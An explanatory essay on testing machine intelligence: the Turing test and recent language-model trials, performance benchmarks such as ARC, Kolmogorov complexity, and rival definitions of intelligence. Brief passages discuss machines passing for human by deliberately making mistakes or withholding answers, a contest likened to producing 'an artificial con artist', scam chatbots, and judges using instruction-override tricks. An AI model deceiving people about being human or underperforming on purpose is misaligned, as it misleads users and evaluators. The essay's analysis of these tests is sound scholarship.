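# Measuring machine intelligence by performance instead of by human judges

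## Human judges and task scores: two ways to test a machine

Researchers test machine intelligence in two main ways. In an imitation test, a human judge interacts with the machine, usually by typing messages, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell it from a person. The standard example is the Turing test, which goes back to a 1950 paper by the mathematician Alan Turing. With a performance measure, the tester gives the machine tasks of perception, prediction, planning or learning and scores the results by a fixed rule, so no human judge is needed.

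GPT-4.5, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025, took both kinds of test. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes the imitation test. People chatted by text with the model and another person at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was human. When the researchers had instructed GPT-4.5 to play a human character, people picked it as the human 73% of the time.

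The other test consisted of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each solver gets two attempts, and a computer compares the answer with the correct grid. ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs these puzzle sets, reported that GPT-4.5 solved 10.3% of the older set, ARC-AGI-1, and none of the newer one, ARC-AGI-2. People solved 60% of ARC-AGI-2 on average. Later systems did far better, and IntuitionLabs lists a top score of 97.9% as of April 2026.

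In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, who devised the ARC puzzles, sorts tests of machine intelligence by method. In human review, judges observe how a system responds. A benchmark is a set of test inputs with known desired outcomes. In peer confrontation, the system competes against other machines or people, as in chess. Hernández-Orallo classifies tests in nearly the same way in *AI Evaluation* (2014). Chess ratings count as performance measures because they involve no judge's opinion, although they measure a player only relative to its opponents. All these methods examine only behaviour. An analyst can read the code of a simple enough program and prove how well it will perform, but Hernández-Orallo points out that this becomes difficult or impossible as systems grow more complex.

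### Where people enter a measure

A score that a computer calculates by rule can still depend on people. ARC-AGI-2 has no judge, but people wrote its puzzles, other people tried them out, and the 60% comes from human test takers. A human reference is any point where human judges, behaviour or scores enter a measure. People can enter in five roles: the judge, the model to imitate, the task writers, the norm group whose results determine a task's difficulty, and the baseline that a machine's score has to reach.

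Human judges are also used well outside imitation tests. *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test* (Hernández-Orallo, 2020) separates the effort of producing a task from the effort of solving it and of verifying the solution. Checking whether a robot has found its way out of a maze takes no thought, because it is either out or still inside. But automatic metrics do poorly on translated poems, and a human reader usually decides whether the translation is any good.

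In the Turing test, the model to imitate is a real person in the second chat. An answer key can also contain a human model, though it is harder to spot. In many image-recognition benchmarks, people labelled the pictures, so a perfect score means perfect agreement with the labellers, and Hernández-Orallo asks what "superhuman" vision could mean on such a test. He contrasts this with brain cancer diagnosis, where the patient's health over the following years determines the correct answer, whatever the doctors predicted. Some researchers deliberately use humans as the model. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) recommends comparing machines closely with human judgments and specifying which aspects of human behaviour a machine is supposed to capture.

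People who design tests bring their own ways of thinking to the tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's puzzle contest, describes ARC-AGI-2 as a set of human-created tasks that rest on "Core Knowledge priors", which are basic notions people acquire early in life, such as that of an object. The public training puzzles exist partly to expose solvers to those notions. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Legg and Hutter give an older example from animal research. Rats learn some relationships much more easily through smell than through their other senses, so an examiner who thinks in pictures may design a test that misses what rats can do.

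IQ tests use norm groups. The original IQ divided a child's mental age by the child's real age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a normal twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. Modern tests drop mental age and place each person on a bell curve with a mean of 100. Legg and Hutter stress that both kinds of score measure performance relative to a larger group, so the same answers would give a different IQ in a different group.

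A norm group can also set the difficulty of individual questions. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) propose rating each question by the share of the world's population that would get it right. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, a question that one person in ten can answer has difficulty 1, and a question that one in a hundred can answer has difficulty 2. Because nobody has tested the world's population, the researchers start from existing samples, such as the pupils who sat the international PISA school tests, and have a language model estimate how everybody else would do.

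Then there is the human baseline, the score (or, in some games, the number of steps) that people achieved on the same task. Here the choice of people matters a great deal:

- *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for tracking progress towards machines with abilities as broad as a person's, asks for a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.
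- *TasteVal* (2026), a test of skill in choosing and interpreting experiments, uses specialists. Its makers recruited 24 people with directly relevant research experience, paid them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, had at least two of them attempt each task, and took the best attempt as the baseline.

A machine at "human level" on one of these measures could be far above or below it on the other. The scale of the score matters too. One game-playing program scored 999,990 points in Pac-Man, where Hernández-Orallo cites estimates of about 15,693 points for average human play and 266,330 for the best. The program's score is about 64 times the average and nearly 4 times the best, but he considers such ratios meaningless as comparisons of skill because the game's designers could have chosen any scale for the points.

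The people whose results determine which tasks a test keeps can also supply the human score that machines have to match. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) is a benchmark of short tasks that people should find easy and language models may not. Human authors wrote the tasks, and four other people attempted each of 315 candidates with pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. They answered correctly 80.3% of the time. The makers removed every task that fewer than three of the four had solved, and after further selection kept 136. The human baseline for those tasks, calculated from the same trials, is 90.8%. Part of the rise comes from the selection, because the baseline cannot be below 75% if at least three of four people solved each task.

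It therefore helps to know what role each person played in a test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format for reporting test results. One entry covers the people who served as a reference and the conditions they worked under, and a separate entry covers any human judges, how the testers recruited them and how far they agreed. The following sections describe which of the five human roles remain in each measure.

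### Agent, environment and reward

To measure intelligence without human judges, a tester first needs a way to describe a test that doesn't refer to them. Legg and Hutter take theirs from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from trial and reward. The agent is whatever takes the test, whether a program or a person pressing buttons, and the environment is the task in which it acts. At each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how well the agent is doing. The agent responds with an action, which it can choose using everything that has happened so far. Its goal is to collect as much reward as possible.

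The reward replaces the instructions that people get in an exam. Many machines understand no language, but they can still learn a task from rewards, as a dog can learn a trick from well-timed treats. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that this generality makes a bad score harder to interpret, because the agent may have been unable to solve the task or may never have worked out what the task was.

One example is the Two Coins Game. In each round, somebody tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will come up. The player wins both coins if the guess is correct and nothing otherwise. The player is the agent, and the guess is its action. The environment is everything that tosses the coins and pays out the money. The observation is the number of heads, and the reward is $1 or $0.

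With two fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and no heads or two heads a quarter of the time each. An agent that always guesses 1 therefore earns an average of 50 cents a round, and no other strategy does better. If each coin instead lands heads with probability 0.8, two heads come up 64% of the time and one head only 32%. The agent that always guesses 1 then averages 32 cents a round, while an agent that tracks the results and switches to 2 soon averages 64 cents. Guessing 2 earns more than guessing 1 whenever the probability of heads is above two thirds. Because both agents look equally good with fair coins, a second environment is needed to show that one of them learns.

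Almost any test fits this scheme, including the imitation test. There the judge is part of the environment, the judge's messages are the observations, and the verdict is the reward. In these terms, the imitation test differs from the Two Coins Game in that a person's opinion, rather than the coins, decides the reward.

A single environment says little about general ability, so testers combine many. Hernández-Orallo writes the usual combination as a weighted average:

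Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)]

Here π is the agent, M is the set of tasks, and μ is one task from the set. R(π, μ) is the agent's result on that task, and E denotes its expected value, since the result may depend partly on chance. The weight p(μ) sets how much the task counts, and the sum runs over all the tasks in M. The weights can change which agent scores higher. Suppose machine A scores 0.9 on word problems and 0.2 on mazes, while machine B scores 0.5 on both. With equal weights, A leads by 0.55 to 0.5. If mazes count for three quarters of the total, B leads by 0.5 to 0.375. A test maker can choose the weights by taste, which makes the score depend on personal preferences again, or can look for a principle. Legg and Hutter use simplicity as the principle in their measure of universal intelligence, giving simpler environments more weight.

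### Simplicity and program length

Occam's razor is the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests for people rely on it, usually implicitly. A typical question gives the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 and asks for the next number. The expected answer is 10, by the rule that the number in position k is 2k. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers, and it gives 58 as the fifth.

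The long formula equals 2k plus 2(k − 1)(k − 2)(k − 3)(k − 4). The added product is zero at each of the first four positions because one of its brackets is zero there. At the fifth position it is 48, making the total 58. With a different number in front of the brackets, the sequence could continue with any value. The four given numbers therefore don't determine that the next is 10, and anyone who marks 58 as wrong is relying on a preference for simple rules.

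Occam's razor can fail in a particular case. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" for each. Answering yes wins the note, so after a dozen rounds a sensible player will keep saying yes. But the player doesn't know that answering yes in round 13 means being shot. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say no and live. The sensible player still made the more intelligent choice given the available information. Legg and Hutter therefore want a test to reward the use of Occam's razor on average over many environments, even if it sometimes fails.

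If simplicity is to set the weights in a formula, it has to be a number. Most people would agree that 2k is simpler than the long polynomial, but asking them would bring back the human judge. Kolmogorov complexity, which takes its name from the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, replaces their opinion with a length. The complexity of an object, written as a string of 0s and 1s, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it:

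K(x) = the smallest length of any program p for which U(p) = x

U stands for the computer that runs the program. A string of a trillion zeros would fill a large disk, but its complexity is tiny because a very short program can print it by repeating one instruction a trillion times, and the number one trillion takes only about 40 bits to write down. A string of a trillion digits from coin tosses, beginning 111010110000010, has no pattern to exploit, so a program can hardly do better than contain the whole string and print it.

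Counting shows that nearly all long strings are of this second sort. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs more than ten bits shorter than that. Since each program prints at most one string, fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. Simple objects are therefore rare, and K distinguishes them from the rest. However, no procedure can compute K exactly for every string, which is a serious practical drawback. To be sure of having found the shortest program, one would have to know what all the shorter ones do, but some of those run forever, and there is no general way to tell which.

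The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in. The reference machine, U in the formula, is the computer or language a researcher chooses for measuring program lengths. Switching to a second machine raises an object's complexity by at most the length of q, a program that lets the second machine imitate the first, because any program for the first machine will run on the second with q in front of it. This limit is the same for every object, and Legg and Hutter expect it to be small for reasonable machines.

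The constant can be large for unusual machines. An engineer could build a machine with a one-bit command for printing a particular random string of a million digits, and on that machine the string would count as one of the simplest objects. Even between two ordinary languages, the constant matters more for short objects than for long ones. A difference of a few hundred bits is negligible for a string with a complexity of a trillion bits, but it can easily change which of two patterns counts as simpler when each takes only a few dozen bits to describe.

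## The imitation test: how it is run and what it measures

Turing wanted to take people's opinions out of the definition of thinking, much as program length takes them out of the definition of simplicity. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he asks "Can machines think?" and considers defining the words by their normal use. That would make the answer depend on an opinion poll, which he calls absurd, so he replaces the question with a game. The game still needs a human judge, but the judge only decides which of two hidden players is which, and anyone can check afterwards whether the decision was right.

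### Turing's game

The game starts with three people and no machine:

1. A man, a woman and a judge take part. The judge sits in a separate room and knows the other two only as X and Y.
2. The judge asks them questions. They reply in typed text, so their voices and handwriting give nothing away.
3. The man tries to make the judge choose wrongly, while the woman tries to help the judge.
4. The judge says which of them is the man and which is the woman.
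5. A machine then takes the man's place, and they play again.

Turing's new question is whether the judge will go wrong as often when the machine plays as when the man does. The test therefore relies on people to set the baseline as well as to judge. Later in the paper, Turing has the machine play against a man, and most testers since then have asked judges to find the human. Hayes and Ford (1995), in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, point out that this changes the judge's task, since a judge who is trying to find the woman isn't watching for signs of a machine.

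Turing predicted that by about 2000, a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (125 megabytes) would play the game so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. Judges would therefore mistake the machine for the human at least 30% of the time. He didn't propose this figure as a pass mark.

### What the rules leave open

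The test can be run with two parties or three. In a two-party test, the judge talks to one witness, which may be a person or a machine, and says whether it is human. The result depends heavily on how suspicious the judge is, since a judge who calls every witness human will pass every machine. In a three-party test, the judge talks to both a person and a machine, knowing that exactly one is human. The judge can compare them directly, and random guessing would give the machine an average score of 50%.

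In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) expected the three-party version to be harder for machines. In two-party tests they cite, people judged OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to be human 54% and 77% of the time. In three-party tests of older language models, judges had spotted the machine more than 90% of the time. The models differed, so these figures can't isolate the effect of adding a second witness.

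The length of the conversation is also not fixed. Five minutes has become customary, but a longer conversation might expose more. Judges can be specialists or members of the public, and the organisers can pay them for correct answers or let them practise. The machine's instructions also matter, because without any, a language model would fail for a trivial reason, such as saying that it is an AI.

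### The experiments by Jones and Bergen

The 73% result for GPT-4.5 comes from an experiment with 126 psychology students at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. Each played eight rounds of up to five minutes, four as the judge and four as the human witness. After exclusions, Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

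The researchers gave GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B two sets of instructions. The basic version told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge it was human, and gave it background such as recent news. The persona version also told it to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that picks out keywords and turns the user's own sentences into questions, and GPT-4o with the basic instructions.

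This is how often judges chose each machine over the person:

| Machine | Students | Prolific participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if judges are no better than chance at finding the human. With the persona, both models passed in both groups. With basic instructions, they passed only among the Prolific participants. Even the basic versions met the figure in Turing's forecast, since judges found the human 64% of the time against GPT-4.5 and 62% against LLaMa. They met it about 25 years later than he expected.

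Hayes and Ford had objected to this kind of pass rule long before, arguing that an experiment that succeeds by finding no difference can never be conclusive, because cleverer or more attentive judges might have found one. The games against ELIZA are a partial check on this. Judges identified the human in 77% of them, so they were paying enough attention to catch a weak imitation, but the result doesn't show how experts would do against GPT-4.5.

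GPT-4.5's score raises a different problem, because 73% is well above chance. Reversing the judges' verdicts would have identified the human 73% of the time, so the judges could tell the two apart but were usually wrong about which was which. Jones and Bergen reply that some real people would also beat others at seeming human. They think judges compare each witness with their idea of how humans and machines behave, and that GPT-4.5 fitted the idea of a human better than most people did.

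More time didn't help the judges much. In a repeat with 205 Prolific participants and compulsory 15-minute conversations, judges picked GPT-5 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. (OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then.) Smaller experiments have varied the setting:

- *Finnish.* *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model also passed a three-party test in Finnish. Only 36 people completed it.
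- *Group conversation.* In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 language models talked in mixed groups, and every participant was both judge and witness. Some models still passed for human.

### What the judges look for

Turing imagined judges asking for a sonnet, setting a chess problem and checking arithmetic. The judges in the 2026 experiments made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often explained their verdicts by citing the witness's writing style. Some judges chose ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude.

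Judges who chose a witness as the human because it didn't know something tended to be right. To pass, a modern model therefore has to withhold some answers it could give. Turing expected this. In his sample conversation, the witness takes 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing later explains that a machine could make such mistakes deliberately. But if a machine can do worse on the test by adding correctly, the test is an odd measure of intelligence. Bergen told UC San Diego that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

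The first contest for the Loebner Prize, an annual award for the most human-like program, shows how much the result depends on the judges and their rules. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) describes the contest, held in Boston in 1991. Ten members of the public served as judges and talked with six programs and two people for about seven minutes each. Every witness had a fixed topic, and the rules forbade judges to use "trickery or guile". The judges ranked the witnesses from least to most human and drew a line between those they took for machines and those they took for people.

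On average, both people ranked above all the programs. But five judges placed the winning program on the human side of the line. Its topic was "whimsical conversation", so its irrelevant replies could pass as whimsy. Judges placed Cynthia Clay, who talked about Shakespeare, on the machine side three times according to Shieber and twice according to the organiser, Robert Epstein. One judge reasoned that no human would know so much about Shakespeare. That reasoning failed in 1991, when the programs were crude, but it would work much better against the language models of 2026.

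Shieber asked the winning program's author, Joseph Weintraub, how he would have identified it as a program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish, which the rules didn't allow, to see whether the program repeated it later. Jones and Bergen's data support his suggestion. Their judges were most accurate when they wrote something strange or tried standard tricks for overriding a model's instructions, although few of them did so, and those few may have been more skilful in general.

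The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who chaired the prize committee, had argued in 1985 against restricting the judges' questions, because restrictions lead people to overestimate the programs. The best argument for the imitation test is also that a judge can raise almost any subject and then follow up on the answer. Turing compares this to an oral exam, in which an examiner finds out whether a student understands a poem or has merely memorised remarks about it. No machine can prepare by memorising a fixed list of questions. But judges have to use this freedom, and so few asked about chess or mathematics that the 2026 pass rates are weak evidence of the machines' ability in either.

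Ordinary judges are the right ones for testing deception, because a scammer's chatbot has to convince members of the public, who mostly make small talk. A high pass rate matters for this purpose whether or not the machine is intelligent. Jones and Bergen describe the test as a measure of whether a machine can stand in for a person without anyone noticing. They found that neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots made people reliably better at spotting the machine.

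### Could an unintelligent machine pass?

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argues that even perfect conversation wouldn't prove intelligence. He imagines programmers who write down every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which one side always replies sensibly. A machine stores them all. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. After each new sentence from the judge, it finds a conversation that begins with everything exchanged so far and does the same. The machine would always reply sensibly, but Block says it would have "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply.

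With ten possible remarks at each turn, five exchanges would require 111,110 stored replies. For an hour of ordinary English, Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences and a hundred sentences per conversation. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ combinations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He accepts that nobody could build a machine that stored all the replies, but a single conceivable counterexample is enough to refute the definition he disputes, that intelligence is the capacity to converse sensibly.

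Block's argument is a much weaker reason to doubt the intelligence of a real machine that passes. A real machine can't be Block's table, so it has to generate its replies from far less stored material, which is one reason some researchers link the Turing test to text compression. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, disputes the thought experiment and argues that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine, rather than its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence.

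Legg and Hutter accept the conclusion that Block finds absurd. They define intelligence by success in a wide range of environments, so a table that succeeded in all of them would be highly capable, whatever was inside it. The disagreement is partly about the word "intelligence", which Block uses for the possession of thought or reason and Legg and Hutter use for a degree of ability. Someone could rely on the table as well as on a person to answer a question, but would need to look inside a machine to find out whether it thinks.

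John Searle's Chinese room is a related thought experiment from 1980. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book for turning Chinese questions into Chinese answers. People outside may think they are talking to a Chinese speaker, but the person inside understands none of the conversation. Searle concludes that following a program isn't enough for understanding. A common reply is that the whole system might understand Chinese even if the person, who is only one part of it, doesn't.

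Turing had already answered a similar objection, that a machine must feel something to count as thinking. He wrote that nobody can directly observe another person's feelings either, and that people normally infer from others' behavior that they think. He saw no good reason to hold machines to a stricter standard. His reply supports treating conversation as reasonable evidence of thought, although it can't rule out cases like Block's, where that evidence is misleading.

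### Could an intelligent machine fail?

Turing granted that a machine might think very differently from a person and fail his game. French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, illustrates the problem with an island where seagulls are the only flying animals. Two philosophers there can't define flight, so they certify a machine as flying only if they can't distinguish it from a seagull on radar. A jet or a bat would fail. French argues that the Turing test likewise detects only human intelligence. Hayes and Ford add that a dog would never win the imitation game, although dogs have cognitive abilities worth studying. They also complain that the contest rewards skill at deception and would produce "an artificial con artist".

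French accepts that a machine that passed would be intelligent, but he thinks none could pass without having lived in the world as people do. His judge would ask what he calls subcognitive questions, which draw on associations that people form without noticing. One is to rate "Flugblogs" from 0 to 10 as a name for a breakfast cereal, and another is to rate dry leaves as hiding places. The judge puts the questions to a group of people beforehand, then picks as the human the witness whose ratings are closer to the group's average.

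Two language models passed in 15-minute conversations, although neither has had physical experiences such as falling off a bicycle. Jones and Bergen found that questions about human experiences were among the least effective, possibly because the models' training text contains many descriptions of such experiences. These results count against French's prediction for ordinary judges, but they don't refute it for his own version of the test, because none of these judges came with a prepared set of ratings.

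Others have proposed giving the machine a body. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad proposed a Total Turing Test, in which the machine would also have to see, move and handle objects as a person does. French (2000) argues in *Peeking behind the screen* that this is unnecessary, because suitable typed questions can reveal even physical differences between the machine and a person.

### Machines as judges

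In an inverted Turing test, a machine does the judging. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tried this with speech. Nine AI models had to decide whether the responses in spoken dialogues came from people or machines. They were right 45% of the time on average. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 63% of the time, compared with 73% for human judges. Several models classified most of the dialogues as human.

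*Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) gives automated judges 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's experiments. The records show which witness was human in each pair, so a computer can score the judge's answers by a fixed rule. The benchmark therefore measures the judge by performance, even though the conversations come from an imitation test.

Leaderboards built on preference votes keep human judges but drop the human witness. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a request, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then calculates ratings from many such votes, much as in chess. On the usual chess scale, the expected share of wins for model A against model B is

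1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of the time. The visitor is the judge, and the reference is the other model's answer. Nobody has to seem human, so a model can win with an answer that no person could have written so quickly. These leaderboards are therefore not imitation tests, but they share the Turing test's dependence on the judge, because a visitor may prefer a pleasant answer to a correct one.

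Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, keep the imitation and remove the people. Machine A passes against machine B if B can't reliably tell A's imitation of B from another copy of B. B is both the judge and the model to imitate. The condition for passing is

p(A, B) ≤ 1/2 + ε

where p(A, B) is the probability that B judges correctly when its partner is equally likely to be A or another copy of B, and ε is the advantage over guessing that the tester allows. If B recognises its copies 80% of the time and catches A 40% of the time, it is right 60% of the time overall. A then passes if ε is 0.1 but fails if it is 0.05.

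The researchers ran 2,160 of these games with nine language models. Each model's score is the average of how often it fooled the others and how often it judged correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 0.77, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.75 and GPT-5.4 at 0.73, while the small model Ministral 8B scored 0.45. The order is close to that of standard leaderboards, although nobody supplied any test questions. The average hides large differences between the two skills. GPT-5.4 fooled other models 91% of the time but judged correctly only 55% of the time, little better than guessing.

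Mitropolsky and colleagues also examined what the judges asked. Among the games with questions their software could classify, 88.5% included questions about identity or style, and 62.6% included questions about subjects such as mathematics, science or logic. A model could therefore gain an advantage by knowing its rivals' habits. When the researchers told the three strongest models to ignore style, most results stayed about the same, but some changed, especially when Claude Opus 4.6 was the judge. The ranking probably reflects both general ability and familiarity with the other models.

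The test also has a version of French's seagull problem, since an agent can be more capable than B and still fail to pass for B. In the paper's example, B asks its partner for a password that all copies of B know, so no outsider could pass, however intelligent. In a variant of the test, A may question a copy of B before the game begins, so it can ask for the password. This preparation also helped in practice. Claude Opus 4.6 could usually spot Gemini 3.1 Pro's imitation of it, but no longer could after Gemini had questioned a copy of Claude.

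## Choosing what to measure when experts disagree about intelligence

A performance measure needs no judge, but somebody still has to choose its tasks and scoring rule. A definition of intelligence would be the natural guide, but researchers have produced too many. *A collection of definitions of intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists about 70, and Pei Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* cites a 2018 survey that found hundreds. Many differ only in emphasis, but some would lead to opposite rankings of the same two machines.

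### Four definitions

In their paper on universal intelligence, Legg and Hutter quote ten expert definitions, mostly from psychologists, and find that they share a picture of somebody who interacts with an environment, tries to succeed at something and has to cope with situations that nobody could fully anticipate. They therefore define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The definition omits reasoning, planning and memory because Legg and Hutter regard them as means to success, and a machine might succeed through abilities that people lack. They turn the definition into a formula based on average reward over all computable environments.

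Wang defines intelligence as a system's capacity to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Limited resources can still be sufficient. A pocket calculator, for example, has little memory but enough for every sum it accepts, so it needs no intelligence in Wang's sense. An intelligent system has finite hardware, must respond in real time, and must accept tasks it doesn't yet know how to do. The opposite of intelligence is a fixed ability, which Wang calls instinct in animals and computation in computers.

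Wang judges adaptation by the attempt, so a system that adjusts sensibly to its past experience counts as adaptive even if the future turns out differently and the adjustment makes things worse. Crosby and Shevlin (2020) think task success should count for somewhat more, as it does when people call an animal or a human expert intelligent.

Chollet (2019) defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. He argues that skill alone is a poor guide because developers can raise a system's skill as much as they like with built-in knowledge or training data.

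Other researchers measure intelligence by useful work. In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test", which measures progress by the fraction of people's ordinary jobs that machines can do acceptably. Wang asks why these jobs should require intelligence when other tasks don't. Once a computer can do a task, people also tend to change their minds and decide that it never required intelligence. *What is Meant by AGI?* (2024) attributes this reaction to the developers having solved the problem themselves, while the machine learned nothing about it.

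### A worked example

Suppose two machines play a series of unfamiliar games. Each game lasts 100 rounds, and each correct move earns one point. The slow machine fills a data centre and spends an hour on each move, simulating millions of possibilities. It scores nothing in the first 20 rounds of each game while it works out the rules, then makes every move correctly. The quick machine runs on a phone and moves within a second. It works out the rules in 5 rounds, then makes 80% of its moves correctly.

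The table simplifies each definition to a single comparison:

| Definition | Comparison | Slow machine | Quick machine | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achieving goals (Legg and Hutter) | Points per game, no time limit | 80 | 76 | Slow |
| Adapting with insufficient resources (Wang) | Points per game, one minute per move | 0 | 76 | Quick |
| Acquiring skills efficiently (Chollet) | Final accuracy divided by rounds of learning | 0.05 | 0.16 | Quick |
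| Useful work (Nilsson) | Can it do a job that needs 95% accuracy? | Yes | No | Slow |

The one-minute limit is an assumption, because Wang's definition specifies neither a score nor a deadline. With two hours per move, the slow machine would lead again. Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, accepts Wang's definition as one among several but finds it inexact, and the missing deadline is one example. The division in Chollet's row is only a rough stand-in for his measure, which also accounts for prior knowledge. An employer who needed the work within the hour would have to reject the slow machine.

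Even Legg and Hutter's ranking depends on how many rounds the test lasts. In a game of 80 rounds, both machines score 60 points, and in any shorter game the quick one wins. Legg and Hutter raise the same issue when they ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, since the child may learn faster but the adult makes fewer mistakes. The psychologist Raymond Cattell called these two qualities fluid intelligence, a flexible ability to deal with new problems, and crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and abilities a person has acquired.

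Legg and Hutter's view is closer to the child's. Someone who solves a hard problem immediately may have seen it before, and someone with unlimited time may solve it by trying every possibility. They conclude that intelligence is the ability to learn as quickly as the problem allows. But they count speed in rounds of experience, so their measure doesn't penalize a slow machine for computing for an hour between moves.

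### Should the definition include limited resources?

Legg and Hutter say that adding resource limits to a definition of intelligence is "either superfluous, or wrong". If every possible machine has limited resources, the definition doesn't need to mention them. If some future kind of computer escaped the limits, it would be odd to call the resulting machines unintelligent just because they had too much computing power. They also imagine a rat that can learn and solve problems as well as a person. They think nobody would call the rat more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller. They consider efficiency an important but separate goal for AI research.

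Wang replies that every intelligence test has a time limit, stated or implied, and that people don't usually consider it intelligent to solve a problem by checking every possibility. Yet AIXI, the ideal agent that would get the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure, works in roughly that way. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang adds that systems with limited and unlimited resources have "fundamentally different properties", and that a limited system doesn't necessarily become more like an unlimited one as its resources grow.

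Wang's definition requires a system to cope when it has too little time or knowledge to be sure of the right answer. It gives no credit for being small, so the rat is a good argument against dividing ability by brain size but not against Wang's definition. In chess, for example, a program with unlimited time can examine every continuation and choose the best move. With only one second, the same program may examine a tiny fraction of them and lose to a program that follows a few good rules of thumb. Ranking methods by their performance with unlimited computing could therefore be a bad guide to which real machine will do better.

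The disagreement is easier to handle for a test designer. Any machine that takes the test has finite resources, and the designer can set a deadline, record how much computation the machine uses, and publish both with the score. Readers who agree with Legg and Hutter can then ignore the amount of computation.

### What makes a test valid

A test may fail to measure intelligence, whichever definition the tester prefers. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is named after. It differs from reliability, which means that the same test taker gets about the same score each time. A bathroom scale used as an intelligence test would be very reliable but not valid, because it measures weight.

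Validity also depends on who takes the test. Some intelligence tests ask people to remember digits or do arithmetic, and Legg and Hutter note that people once saw these abilities as hallmarks of intelligence. Both tasks are trivial for a computer, so questions and scoring that reveal something about a person reveal almost nothing about a machine.

Most standard intelligence tests are static, meaning they pose one-off problems and don't observe the test taker learning. A person with a great capacity to learn but little schooling may therefore do badly. In a dynamic test, the examiner gives feedback after each attempt and watches how the person improves. This takes more time and gives the examiner more chances to influence the result, but Legg and Hutter point out that software can act as the examiner when the test taker is a machine.

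### Four ways to proceed without agreement

Researchers can stipulate a precise definition, as Legg and Hutter do. To judge such definitions, Wang borrows four requirements that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap set for a definition of probability. The definition should be similar to the ordinary concept, exact, fruitful for research, and simple. These requirements can conflict, and researchers weigh them differently. The evidence for or against a definition is how well it fits clear cases. For example, a definition that ranks a sorting program above a chimpanzee fails on similarity, even if its formula is elegant.

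A stipulated definition doesn't have to be easy to test. Legg and Hutter compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no significant regularity of any kind, which nobody can check completely. If mathematicians had defined randomness as passing a particular list of tests, somebody could construct a sequence that passed them all despite having an obvious pattern. Keeping the definition separate from the tests avoids this problem, but the tester then has to show that the practical test estimates the quantity in the definition.

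The psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in 1923 that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure. This definition has a serious basis, although it sounds circular. People who do well at one kind of mental task tend to do well at others, and Charles Spearman named this tendency the g-factor, where g stands for general intelligence. A researcher can choose to measure g without first deciding what it consists of. To do so, the researcher needs evidence that scores on very different tasks rise and fall together, even when somebody adds tasks that the original test makers never considered.

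Legg and Hutter use such findings to argue that the disagreement is less serious than it appears. Psychologists still dispute the details of the definition, but they widely accept that standard tests, when used correctly, all measure about the same thing, and that a person's score is stable over time and predicts later academic performance. They still debate whether the tests capture only part of intelligence and whether they favour particular groups.

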